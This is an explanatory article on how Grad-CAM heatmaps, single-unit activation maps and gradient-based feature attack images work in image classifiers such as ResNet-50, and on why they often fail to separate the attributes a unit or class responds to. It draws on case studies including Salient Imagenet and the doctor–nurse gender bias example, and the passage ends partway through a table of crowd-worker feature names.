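# Limits of Grad-CAM heatmaps and feature attack images for explaining what a vision model responds to

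## How heatmaps and feature attack images are made

Researchers use Grad-CAM heatmaps and feature attack images to show what an image classifier, or a single unit inside it, responds to. A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a photograph that contribute most to a class score or a unit's value. To make a feature attack image, an optimiser alters a photograph's pixels step by step to raise the value of one chosen unit, which should make whatever activates the unit more conspicuous. Despite its name, a feature attack is an explanation tool, not a security attack.

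Interest in these images comes largely from a known fault of image classifiers, which can reach the right answer by relying on the wrong part of the scene. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to tell camels from cows that associated green pasture with cows and so failed on cows photographed on sandy beaches. A test score on ordinary photographs would not reveal this fault, because most cows in them stand on grass. An image showing what the network responds to might reveal it, but viewers often cannot interpret such images. A heatmap may cover several attributes at once (visual properties a person could name, such as wires, green background or striped texture), and a feature attack image may look strange or blend several things together.

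### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-50, the convolutional network that Singla and Feizi used, takes in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. It outputs 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1,300 training pictures per class.

Layers of filters lie between the input picture and the network's output. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The output is a new grid, called a channel map, with high numbers where the local pattern fits the filter. Each layer has many filters and so produces many channel maps, and the next layer's filters run over all of those maps together. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, later ones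 to textures and parts of objects. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses each filter's pattern, so people have to work out afterwards what a filter responds to.

ResNet-50 halves the height and width of its maps five times, so its last convolutional layer has 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 input pixels, but only loosely, because every layer of filters widens the area that feeds into a cell. By the last layer, a cell's value can depend on nearly the whole photograph.

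Write $A^k_{pq}$ for the number in row $p$ and column $q$ of channel map $k$. The network next averages each map into a single value,

$$r_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}, \qquad Z = 49,$$

and these 2,048 averages form the penultimate layer. Each is the value of one unit. The averaging throws away place. A map with 9.8 in one cell and zero in the other 48 gives a unit value of 0.2, and so does a map with 0.2 in every cell, although the one may come from a small, distinct object and the other from a faint texture across the whole scene.

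The final step is linear. The score of class $c$ is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k\, r_k,$$

where $w^c_k$ is a weight that training has fixed for that unit and that class, and $b^c$ is a constant. (A further function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.) Because the formula is a plain sum, anyone can read off how much each unit contributes to a class. Singla and Feizi did this to choose which units to examine. For each class they took the training images to which the network gave that class, averaged each unit's value over them, and multiplied the average by the unit's weight. A unit with an average of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the score of a typical picture. They kept the five units with the largest products for each class, since 2,048 per class would be far too many for people to inspect.

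### The Grad-CAM formula

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heatmap method meant to work for any convolutional network. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only for networks that average their last channel maps and compute the class scores directly from those averages. Grad-CAM replaces CAM's fixed weights with gradients, which can be computed for all convolutional networks.

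The calculation begins with one photograph and one class $c$. The network processes the photograph, and the user takes the class score $y^c$ before the softmax. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{pq}}$$

for every cell of every map in the chosen layer. Each of these gradients expresses how fast the class score would rise if that one cell's value rose a little. Averaging them over a map yields one weight per channel:

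$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{pq}}.$$

The method then adds up the channel maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Selvaraju and Cogswell's group included it to keep only the cells that support the class. Negative cells probably belong to other objects, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. The result is a small grid, 7 by 7 for ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 for VGG, an older network on which they ran many of their tests. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending the nearest cells. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and colours them. The enlargement produces the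 soft round blobs in published heatmaps, so the edges of the blobs do not trace the edges of anything in the scene.

The maps can come from any layer, but they usually come from the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail.

In ResNet-50, the class score depends on each cell only through the average and the linear step, so the gradient equals $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell of map $k$, and averaging over the 49 cells leaves it unchanged. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by 49, and the rescaling cancels that division. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) state the equivalence in a short companion paper, also called *Grad-CAM*. It follows that, at this layer and before the ReLU, the values in the 49 cells add up exactly to the class score minus the constant $b^c$.

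Each cell of the heatmap holds a total over 2,048 channels. Suppose that in one cell a channel for cat faces has the value 4 and the weight 0.5, a channel for wires has 3 and 0.2, and a channel for sky has 2 and −0.4. The cell's total is 2 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.8. A viewer sees only the colour for 1.8 and cannot recover the three parts. Selvaraju and Cogswell's group ran into a version of this limit. In their picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM for the class "tiger cat" highlighted the cat clearly, but they thought it was unclear from such a coarse map why the network had chosen that particular kind of cat. To bring out the stripes, they multiplied the heatmap by a finer picture made from pixel-level gradients.

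### The map of a single unit

Grad-CAM does not have to start from a class score. As Selvaraju and Das's group point out, any differentiable quantity in the network will do, and the value of a single unit is such a quantity. Put $r_j$ in place of $y^c$. Since $r_j$ is the average of map $j$ and of nothing else, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial r_j}{\partial A^k_{pq}} = \begin{cases} 1/Z & \text{if } k = j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

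The averaged weights are the same: $1/Z$ for channel $j$, zero for the other 2,047. The weighted sum collapses to one term and the heatmap becomes

$$L^{j} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A^j/Z\big) = A^j/Z.$$

The ReLU changes nothing, because ResNet-50 has already applied a ReLU to its last maps, so they contain no negative numbers. Rescaling cancels the factor $1/Z$. Grad-CAM for one averaged unit is therefore that unit's own channel map, enlarged and coloured.

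The papers that pair heatmaps with feature attacks use unit maps. Singla and Feizi make theirs without gradients. They take the unit's channel from the layer before the averaging, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, resize it to the photograph, and overlay it in a colour scale whose red end marks the highest values. They call the result a neural activation map, and the project page of Salient Imagenet, the dataset they built from such maps, describes each of its masks as the map of the corresponding unit. Because a unit map comes from one channel, it avoids the most obvious complaint against Grad-CAM, that a class-level heatmap combines many channels. A unit map can still leave a viewer unsure what the unit responds to, as in the photograph of a cougar behind wires that Singla and Feizi use to motivate the feature attack. This happens when several attributes lie within the same few cells, or when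 the channel responds to more than one of them.

A unit map is rescaled separately for each photograph, so its highest cell is red whether the unit is strongly or barely active. Readers can therefore use the colours to compare places within a photograph, but not to compare how strongly the unit responds to different photographs. Singla and Feizi reduce this problem by showing heatmaps only on a unit's most activating images, the photographs in a dataset on which its value is highest.

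### The feature attack

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, showed people three things for each unit: its most activating images, heatmaps on those images, and feature attacks that start from them. The attack takes a photograph $x$ and searches for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; r_j(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\| \le \rho .$$

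The number $\rho$ is the greatest distance allowed between the new image and the photograph. The search uses gradient ascent. At each step, the computer calculates how the unit's value would change with each of the image's 150,528 colour values, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that raises the unit's value. If the image is now farther than $\rho$ from the photograph, the computer moves it back to that distance. If the unit responds to wires, this process is meant to make more and bolder wires appear while changing the rest of the scene less.

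Singla and Nushi's group used a step size of 1, a budget of 500 and 500 iterations. Singla and Feizi kept the budget of 500 but took 25 steps of size 40. These settings are hard to interpret without a pixel scale and a distance measure, and the 2020 paper gives neither. Both most likely come from the code library of the group whose method the feature attack follows. In the standard procedure described in the library's guide, *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and distance is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences). The code scales each gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by the step size. After each step, it clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

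On those conventions the budget does nothing. Two images lie farthest apart when every colour value differs by the full 1, as between pure black and pure white, and their distance is then

$$\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} = \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388 .$$

A limit of 500 can never take effect. An example in the library's own guide similarly sets a limit of 1,000 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, whose greatest possible distance is about 55. This looks like a way of switching the limit off.

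It is much more likely that the pixel values ran from 0 to 1 than from 0 to 255. If they ran from 0 to 255, a budget of 500 would correspond to about 2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Spread evenly, it would let each colour value move by little more than one level out of 255, which nobody could see, but the published feature attacks contain clearly visible changes. This is still an inference about the code that Singla and Nushi's group ran.

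If that is right, "near the photograph" describes little more than where the search begins. The number of steps and the clipping limit how far the image changes, and pixels with small gradients hardly move. The two papers' settings also differ more than their shared budget suggests. One uses 500 steps of length 1, each changing a typical colour value by less than one level out of 255, for a total path length of 500. The other uses 25 steps of length 40, each changing a typical value by about a tenth of the full range, for a total path length of 1,000. Comparing feature attacks from the two papers therefore means comparing a slow search with a short, coarse one. Other methods start from noise or a grey image, so they have no photograph to preserve.

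### Why the network is a robust one

Gradient ascent on an ordinary network usually produces a useless picture. The unit's value rises sharply, but the image looks unchanged or gains only a faint speckle. Ordinary networks are sensitive to tiny coordinated changes across many pixels, and gradient ascent finds those first because they raise the value with the least change to the image.

Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity. For each training photograph the procedure looks for the small alteration $\delta$ that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to classify the altered picture correctly:

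$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 3} \mathrm{loss}\big(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big].$$

Singla and Feizi used a radius of 3 for their ResNet-50, as did Singla and Nushi's group. On the 0-to-1 scale, this allows an average change of about two levels out of 255 per colour value. A network that has learned to withstand such changes is called robust. Faint speckle has little effect on its units, so an optimiser has to make changes large enough for a person to see.

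Engstrom, Mądry and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior*, reported that the internal values of robust models allow direct visualisation and manipulation of the features in an image, and that an image can be approximately reconstructed from them. The reasoning above does not guarantee this, because training ensures steady behaviour only within a distance of 3, and a feature attack goes far beyond that. The evidence that the pictures remain readable at such distances is empirical, and the finding might hold for some units but not others.

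Robust models are less accurate on normal photographs, so people mostly deploy standard ones. Singla and Nushi's group therefore used a robust model to study a different classifier. They ran each photograph through the robust model and treated its unit values as a list of attributes present in the scene, so they didn't have to pay workers to write labels. They then used decision trees to find units whose values were associated with mistakes by the classifier under study. A decision tree repeatedly splits the photographs by whether some unit's value is above or below a threshold. A group of photographs with many errors might share a low value on a unit for green background, for example.

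In this arrangement, the heatmap and the feature attack image depict a unit of the robust model. The standard classifier has its own 2,048 units, and none of them has to match that unit. A clear picture of wires from the robust model supports the claim that the photographs contain wires, but the robust model's images cannot show whether the standard classifier uses them.

### Where, what and reliance

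A unit map shows where in an image a feature fires. The map is coarse, but it is a direct record of the unit's own activity. Singla and Feizi caution that their approach may still miss signals that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

A location alone doesn't identify a feature, because one location can hold many attributes. "Feature" here means whatever the unit responds to, which may match one attribute, several or none. A useful way to test a name for the feature is to check whether it predicts the unit's response to new photographs. If "wires" is a good name, new photographs with wires should excite the unit, even if they contain no animal, and new photographs of cougars in open country should not. A name can fit every picture a viewer has seen and still fail this test, because those pictures may all share a second attribute that the unit is actually responding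 to.

Singla and Feizi ran a partial check of this kind. For each of 160 units, they took the 65 images of a class that activated the unit most and showed workers the top five beside the bottom five, all with heatmaps. For 152 units (95%), most workers judged that both sets focused on the same attribute. This is good evidence that a pattern seen in five images persists through all 65, but weaker evidence that the attribute has been named correctly. All 65 images belong to one class and activate the unit strongly for that class, so an attribute that always accompanies the true one within the class would pass too. Workers chose between "same", "different" and two options for unclear sets, and had to give reasons and rate their confidence. But the 95% counts only the choice of "same", and workers could agree that two sets of heatmaps matched without agreeing on what the heatmaps showed.

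Those 160 units were the ones that an earlier group of workers had classed as spurious. Singla and Feizi define a core attribute as one that is always part of the object that defines the class, and a spurious attribute as one that is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, like the fingers in photographs of band aids. They first told workers that a spurious attribute is one that could be removed without changing the label, but workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The final definition is based on what belongs to the object, not on what a network responds to, so a classifier may ignore a core attribute or be unaffected by a spurious one.

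Reliance is the question of whether the classifier's answer depends on the feature, and it calls for an intervention. Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted region and counted how many correct answers the classifier lost. With a photograph $x$, a unit map $m$ between 0 and 1, and noise $z$ drawn afresh for every colour value, the altered picture is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies value by value and $\sigma$, usually 0.25, sets the strength. They preferred noise to blacking the region out because classifiers have not trained on pictures with black holes, and a wrong answer might then reflect the hole's strangeness and not the loss of what it covered. On the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 with 95.4% accuracy lost at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise fell on any of the spurious regions, such as water, and at most 4.6 points when it fell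 on a core region such as the bird's head. Wider maps let in more noise in total, so they repeated the comparison with the amounts made similar and found the same trend.

A drop in accuracy after adding noise is evidence that the model relies on what the noise covers. Neither a heatmap nor a feature attack could have supplied this evidence alone. But the noise targets a region defined by the unit map, and Singla and Feizi note that this map overlaps with the attribute and may not cover it completely. On a grid of 32-pixel cells, noise aimed at a thin object also lands on whatever lies beside or behind it, so the drop in accuracy could come from corrupting the object or its surroundings.

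## When a heatmap covers several attributes at once

Heatmaps can help people find and repair a fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each profession from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time.

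Grad-CAM maps of the network's predictions covered people's faces and hair. In keeping with this pattern, the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses, and male nurses as doctors. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures in the search results, and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. Selvaraju's group added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy reached 90% on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, the new network's maps covered a nurse's short sleeves and a doctor's white coat and stethoscope, where the old network's had covered faces and hairstyles.

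It is unclear from the paper whether both accuracies were measured on the same test pictures, so the eight-point gain is only a rough measure of the repair. Still, the maps revealed a problem that did not show up in the model's accuracy on search-engine pictures.

### What a highlighted face leaves open

A face has many attributes in a small area, such as its shape, the hair around it, make-up, glasses, skin colour and signs of age. The maps showed that this area influenced the network's output, but not which attributes did. Selvaraju's group concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype because they also had the pattern of mistakes and the proportions of men and women in the training pictures. Without that evidence, the same maps would also be consistent with a network that had learned to look for glasses.

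Grad-CAM can also highlight faces when the task does not involve gender. In a separate test, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for tracing the outlines of objects. In one photograph of two people, the result covered the faces and missed the clothes. They suggested that faces are the parts that best distinguish people from other objects.

The first network's heatmaps centred on the face, so they gave little sign of other features it may have used. Suppose a classifier used only gender, labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse. On pictures with the search engine's proportions, it would be right for 78% of doctors and 93% of nurses, or 85.5% overall. On a test set with as many men as women in each profession, it would be right half the time. If the test set behind the 82% figure was anywhere near balanced, the first network must have used a good deal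 besides gender, perhaps including the same coats and stethoscopes that the second network used.

Retraining doesn't show which attribute the network used either. Adding male nurses and female doctors to the training data weakens the link between profession and everything that tends to go with gender, including hair length and make-up, so it should work whichever of these the network had used. An engineer can then fix the fault without identifying the exact attribute, but the fix wouldn't help anyone predict how the original network would label a male doctor with long hair.

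The attribute may even be one that people barely notice. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) examines classifiers that separate photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. One heatmap covered almost the whole picture, and two heatmap methods highlighted different regions of the same faces, so viewers could not tell which property the classifier had used. Wang and colleagues then built a case with known cues by darkening regularly spaced rows of pixels by a tenth in 10,000 portraits and pasting a small white square on each. They left a second class of portraits unaltered.

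A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, separated the two classes perfectly. Heatmaps of its attention weights, which determine how it combines the patches, mostly covered large areas of face and background and missed the square. The striped rows ran through those areas, but a viewer who didn't know about them could easily have concluded from the highlighted faces that the network was judging facial features. When the researchers smoothed away the fine detail before training, the heatmaps moved to the square and accuracy stayed at 99.8%. These were attention maps, but a highlighted face is just as hard to interpret in a Grad-CAM map.

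### Ground, wires and a monkey

Researchers proposed feature attacks for examples involving single units, so each heatmap comes from one channel. In one of these examples, from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, the heatmaps are enough to identify what the unit responds to. A viewer cannot tell from the most activating images whether the unit responds to sky, water or ground, but the heatmaps highlight the ground. Singla and Feizi use a similar example and draw the same conclusion.

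The heatmap can separate sky, water and ground here because they occupy different parts of the scene, each large enough to distinguish on a 7 by 7 grid. "Ground" is the best answer of the three, but the unit might respond to sand, a brownish colour or a flat, even texture, which the heatmap can't separate when they lie within the same highlighted area.

Singla and Feizi contrast this with a photograph in which the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires around it. From the heatmap alone, the unit could be detecting cougars, wires, or both. They report that the feature attack clearly shows a focus on the wires. The optimiser could change any part of the photograph, so if it added more wires instead of more cougar, wires were an effective way to raise the unit's value.

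That is evidence that the unit responds to wires, but weaker evidence that it doesn't respond to the cougar. Gradient ascent changes the image in whatever way raises the unit's value fastest, so a unit that responded to both, but more steeply to wires, could produce the same picture. A more direct check would be to paint out the wires and leave the cougar in place. If the unit's value hardly fell, the cougar would have to be part of the explanation.

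In the monkey example, the difficulty is visible only across several photographs. Singla and Nushi's group report that the heatmap falls on the body in one, the tail in another and the face in a third. In the feature attack images, they saw the limbs and tail become more prominent against a green background, and they concluded that the unit appears to focus on the limbs and tail.

This result is less clear than the one for wires. The feature attack added limbs as a new candidate, alongside the three from the heatmaps. A unit for limbs and tails also has no obvious reason to respond to the face, which the heatmaps highlighted. The unit might respond partly to the green background, which the researchers mention only in passing. A unit for brown shapes against green leaves would fit the body, the tail and the face, as well as the limbs in the feature attack.

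A unit name from the same paper makes that possibility hard to dismiss. Singla and Nushi's group list names for units whose values are associated with a classifier's mistakes. They named unit 1911, which they connect with mistakes on the titi, a small South American monkey, "brown color, green background". They do not say whether this is the unit in the monkey example. They had all three kinds of picture when they chose the name, but they listed two attributes without stating how the two relate. The unit might respond to brown fur, to foliage, to either one, or only to brown on green.

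Whether unit 1911 detects foliage or brown would matter to anyone trying to repair the classifier. The standard ResNet-50 misclassified 41.3% of the titi training pictures. Among the pictures where unit 1911 had a value below 0.7329, it misclassified 52.4%, and those pictures accounted for 81.4% of all its titi errors. If the unit detects foliage, an engineer might collect photographs of titis in cages or against the sky. If it detects brown, photographs of titis with fur of another colour, or in different light, might be better. The same ambiguity stopped some of the machine-learning practitioners who tried the method. One of their problem cases was a unit for "sky and wires".

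### How two channels become one colour

A heatmap can fail to separate attributes for four reasons: Grad-CAM adds up channels that detect different things, the map's cells are large, attributes such as colour and texture occupy the same pixels, and the highlighted part can change between photographs. It helps to know which reason applies, because a finer map would help with large cells but not with shared pixels.

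The effect of adding channels is easiest to see with two channels and a map of only four cells. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights that connect the channels to a class. Leaving out the constant that rescaling cancels, the heatmap is

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_1 A^1 + w_2 A^2\big).$$

Suppose channel 1 detects brown colour and fires in the top left cell, where an animal sits. Channel 2 detects leaves and fires in the bottom right. With weights of 0.5 and 1,

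$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both areas turn equally warm. The viewer can't see that two channels are involved, but each channel's weight affects a separate area. Halving $w_2$ would cool the bottom right cell without changing the top left one. Covering each area in turn could show how much each contributes to the score.

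Now let channel 2 detect fur texture instead of leaves. Brown colour and fur texture lie on the same animal, so both channels can have the same map $M$. The heatmap becomes

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 + w_2)\,M\big), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for texture give exactly the same map as 0.1 and 0.9, although the classifier depends almost entirely on colour in the first case and on texture in the second. Weights of 3 and −2 also give this map, although fur texture then counts against the class. Rescaling hides even the size of the sum, so any two weights with a positive total produce the same coloured picture. If the total is negative, as with 0.5 and −0.7, the ReLU leaves the map blank, even though brown colour supports the class.

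The choice of weights doesn't change the heatmap, but it can make a large difference to the classifier. The average of $M$ is 1.5, so the two channels together add 1.5 to the class score whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. If a second photograph shows an equally brown animal with smooth skin, the texture channel stays at zero. The classifier that depends mostly on colour still gets 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from this photograph, while the one that depends mostly on texture gets 0.15. Only a picture in which the colour and texture channels respond differently can distinguish the two classifiers.

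Real channels rarely have identical maps. If the second map is $M + E$, where $E$ is a small difference, the sum before the ReLU is

$$(w_1 + w_2)\,M + w_2\,E,$$

and the only separate trace of $w_2$ is in the term $w_2 E$. When $E$ is small, the trace is faint, and the blending of neighbouring cells during enlargement makes it fainter.

A unit map avoids the sum over the 2,048 last channels, but a single unit can also combine several attributes. The network computes each cell of the unit's channel from a weighted sum of the previous layer's channels. If one of those channels responds to brown and another to fur, and both are active in the same place, the unit map can't show which of them made the unit respond.

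### Shared pixels and large cells

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of shared pixels. If a heatmap for a bird species highlights the beak, a viewer can't tell whether the classifier used the beak's shape, colour or texture. The paper also demonstrates the problem with computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. It uses two small classifiers on top of the same fixed network, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. The two classifiers produced nearly identical Grad-CAM maps for a blue cube and a red ball, all centred on the object. The demonstration used only two images, but the result matches the algebra. Shape and colour lie in the same place, so the maps match even though the classifiers distinguish different attributes.

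In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cubes, balls and cylinders from pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. They identified 175 of the network's 2,048 units as the main carriers of colour and set them to zero. Correct answers on 300 test pictures with balanced colours rose from 227 to 253, but they reported that the Grad-CAM maps stayed spatially stable.

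Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the classifier relying less on its colour shortcut, but the results support that only mildly. On 300 pictures with the same colour bias as the training set, correct answers also rose, from 263 to 286. The gap between correct answers on biased and balanced pictures therefore shrank only from 36 to 33, which could easily be chance. Still, removing a twelfth of the units changed many of the classifier's answers, and a person comparing heatmaps from before and after might have noticed no difference.

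Singla and Nushi's group list 44 names for units connected with classifier failures. About a third combine a colour with an object, a shape or a texture, such as "white truck", "red curtain" and "pinkish animal". A unit called "white truck" might respond to trucks of any colour, or to any large white surface. A heatmap on a white truck would look the same in either case, even if it had a separate value for every pixel.

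Heatmap cells can also be too large to separate attributes. A vertical wire three pixels wide that crosses a 32-by-32-pixel cell covers 96 of its 1,024 pixels, or about 9%. The rest of the cell shows the cougar or whatever else is behind the wire, so a cell highlighted because of the wire mostly highlights what is behind it. A map with one value per pixel could in principle show whether the model responded to the wire or the fur, because they occupy different pixels within the cell.

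Coarse maps can also miss thin objects. In an object-tracing test by Selvaraju and colleagues, the map did not highlight the bicycles in one photograph, and they suspected that its 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for such thin shapes. That grid has four times as many cells as ResNet-50's, and each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Maps from earlier layers have smaller cells, but Selvaraju's group found that the earlier the layer, the worse its map located objects.

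### When the highlighted part changes

A viewer who had seen only the photograph with the highlighted tail could naturally have named the monkey unit "tail". The other photographs make that name doubtful, and neither finer cells nor separate channels would remove the doubt.

At least three explanations are possible. The unit may respond to several parts of a monkey, and the strongest response may depend on which part the photograph shows best. It may respond to something all the parts share, such as brown fur with green behind it. Or it may respond to one part, and the highlights on other parts may come from weaker activity. The colours don't rule out this last explanation, because each unit map has its own scale. It is less likely for the most activating images, which were selected for their high values, but still possible for a photograph further down the list.

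Feature attacks should be most useful here, because they apply the same objective to several photographs. If an optimiser adds tails to every picture, including the one in which the heatmap highlighted the face, there is better evidence for tails than the heatmaps alone could provide. The monkey images allow this comparison, but the result was "limbs and tail", which is still two attributes.

### Signals without a location

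Some attributes, such as gender and race, have no location of their own in an image. Singla and Feizi's caveat about these attributes applies to feature attacks as well as heatmaps. The doctor-and-nurse case is consistent with this caveat. The heatmap helped people find a gender bias, but it only directed them to the face, and they had to infer the role of gender themselves.

Singla and Feizi's procedure has no later step that supplies the rest. Their workers decided whether a highlighted attribute belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Suppose a unit for the class "nurse" responds to women's faces. Workers would see highlighted faces, which are part of the nurse, and would probably choose "main object". The unit would then count as core, even though it has the bias that the method is meant to uncover.

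A defender of heatmaps can reply that this is too much to expect of them, because Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to localise. Their paper's subtitle describes the method as localisation based on gradients, and most of its tests measure how well Grad-CAM finds the right place in a picture. In one, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with the true position of the object. Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5%, including the 30.4% of pictures that the network misclassified, against 61.1% for an older gradient method. In another, they covered patches of 2,510 photographs and ranked the patches by how much the class score changed. This ranking had a correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM's, which was better than the 0.208 for CAM but far below the 1 of perfect agreement. Even the study with crowd workers was about objects, since the workers had to choose which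 of two types of object a picture showed.

The reply is partly fair, since it would be unreasonable to call Grad-CAM a failure because it cannot distinguish beak colour from beak shape. But Selvaraju and colleagues also present their maps as explanations of a network's decisions, and a map can locate an object without explaining the decision. In one of their own tests, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner" and less than one in a quadrillion to "tiger cat". Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is useful for locating cats, but someone who saw only that map could reasonably think that the network had recognised the cat.

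## Asking people to name 1,200 features

The names for the ground, wires and monkey units came from researchers who had helped develop the method and who chose which pictures to publish. For *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla and Nushi's group also asked outsiders. They showed 1,200 visualisations to 312 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and collected 5,971 answers, about five for each visualisation. This is early evidence, from 2020, and covers the units of a single robust ResNet-50.

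Each visualisation depicted one unit for one group of photographs, such as those labelled "goldfinch" or those that a classifier predicted to be white sharks. The 120 groups had an average of ten visualisations each. Workers saw the most activating images, the heatmaps and the feature attacks in three panels. They described the feature in at most three words and again in at most fifteen, rated how easy this was and how confident they felt, and chose the panel that had helped them most.

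### Which panel workers found useful

Workers chose the heatmap in 43.18% of answers, the feature attack in 17.67%, both in 32.14% and neither in 7%. If the "both" answers are counted for each, workers found the heatmap useful in 75% of cases and the feature attack in 50%. When they found the attack useful, they usually found the heatmap useful too.

This is roughly what one would expect if heatmaps usually narrow down the feature and feature attacks settle some of the remaining cases. The percentages don't separate units whose heatmaps covered one attribute from units whose heatmaps covered several, so they can't confirm that explanation. The four published examples with the most votes for the feature attack come from the classes goldfinch, Afghan hound, monarch butterfly and zebra. A zebra's stripes cover its whole body, so a heatmap would mark the zebra without separating stripes from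 shape, while an attack could make the stripes bolder. This reasoning is a guess based on only those four selected examples.

Workers voted for the panel they found helpful, which may not be the one that led to the right name. Suppose a unit responds to green backgrounds, and the feature attack also makes an animal's limbs more prominent. A worker who writes "limbs" could sincerely report that the attack was the most useful panel. Singla and Nushi's group could not catch such a mistake, because nobody knew the true name of any unit.

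Every worker also saw all three panels. Someone who had already guessed "wires" from the heatmaps might have taken the feature attack as confirmation, even though it didn't change their answer. To measure what the attacks added, the researchers would have needed to compare workers who saw only photographs and heatmaps with workers who saw the attacks as well. The published answer choices left out the photographs, so workers who relied on those alone had to answer "neither" or credit a panel they hadn't needed.

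### How the agreement score works

Since the researchers could not mark the descriptions right or wrong, they measured how similar the workers' descriptions of the same visualisation were. They used Word2Vec, a method that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Their version had learned its vectors from Google News articles. They dropped common words such as "the" and averaged the vectors of the rest, which gave one vector $v_a$ for the description by worker $a$. With $m$ workers, the agreement score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

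$$\text{agreement} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{v_a\cdot v_b}{\|v_a\|\,\|v_b\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If one worker wrote "digit" and another wrote "number", this score treats their answers as similar, but a count of shared words would not.

The same property is also a weakness, because words that appear in similar sentences get similar vectors even when they exclude each other, as colour words do. "Black fur" and "white fur" would score as close agreement, although at most one of them can be the right name for a unit that responds to a single colour. Conversely, "wires" and "thin dark lines" might describe the same thing and still score low.

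Length affects the score too. Singla and Nushi's group found that agreement was higher for the longer descriptions, but averaging can produce such a rise without any better agreement. Suppose that any two different words that workers use have a cosine of $\rho$, whichever feature they are describing. If two descriptions contain $n$ such words each, the cosine between their averages is

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

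With $\rho = 0.1$, a pair of two-word descriptions scores 0.18, and a pair of eight-word descriptions scores 0.47. The workers in this calculation agree on nothing, since their words are no more alike than words for different features. Averaging many words cancels what is particular to each one and leaves what they have in common. The value of 0.1 is invented for illustration, but any small positive value produces the same effect.

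The researchers' appendix gives no baseline for the agreement scores, so a score of 0.4 has no clear meaning by itself. They could have computed the same score for descriptions of different visualisations, to see how similar descriptions are when workers aren't looking at the same thing.

### Easy and difficult features

One might expect workers to agree more about features they find easy to describe. The appendix includes five examples that workers found easy and five they found difficult, with some of the short answers for each.

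| Class and unit | Workers' rating | Examples of short answers | Agreement, short | Agreement, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinois (a dog), 813 | easy | black fur; Canid eyes; facial fur; black and white; head region | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Greenhouse, 1933 | easy | plant; colorful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Garden spider, 652 | easy | branching forms; shoes; body of creature; exotic arachnid; black color | 0.18 | 0.32 |
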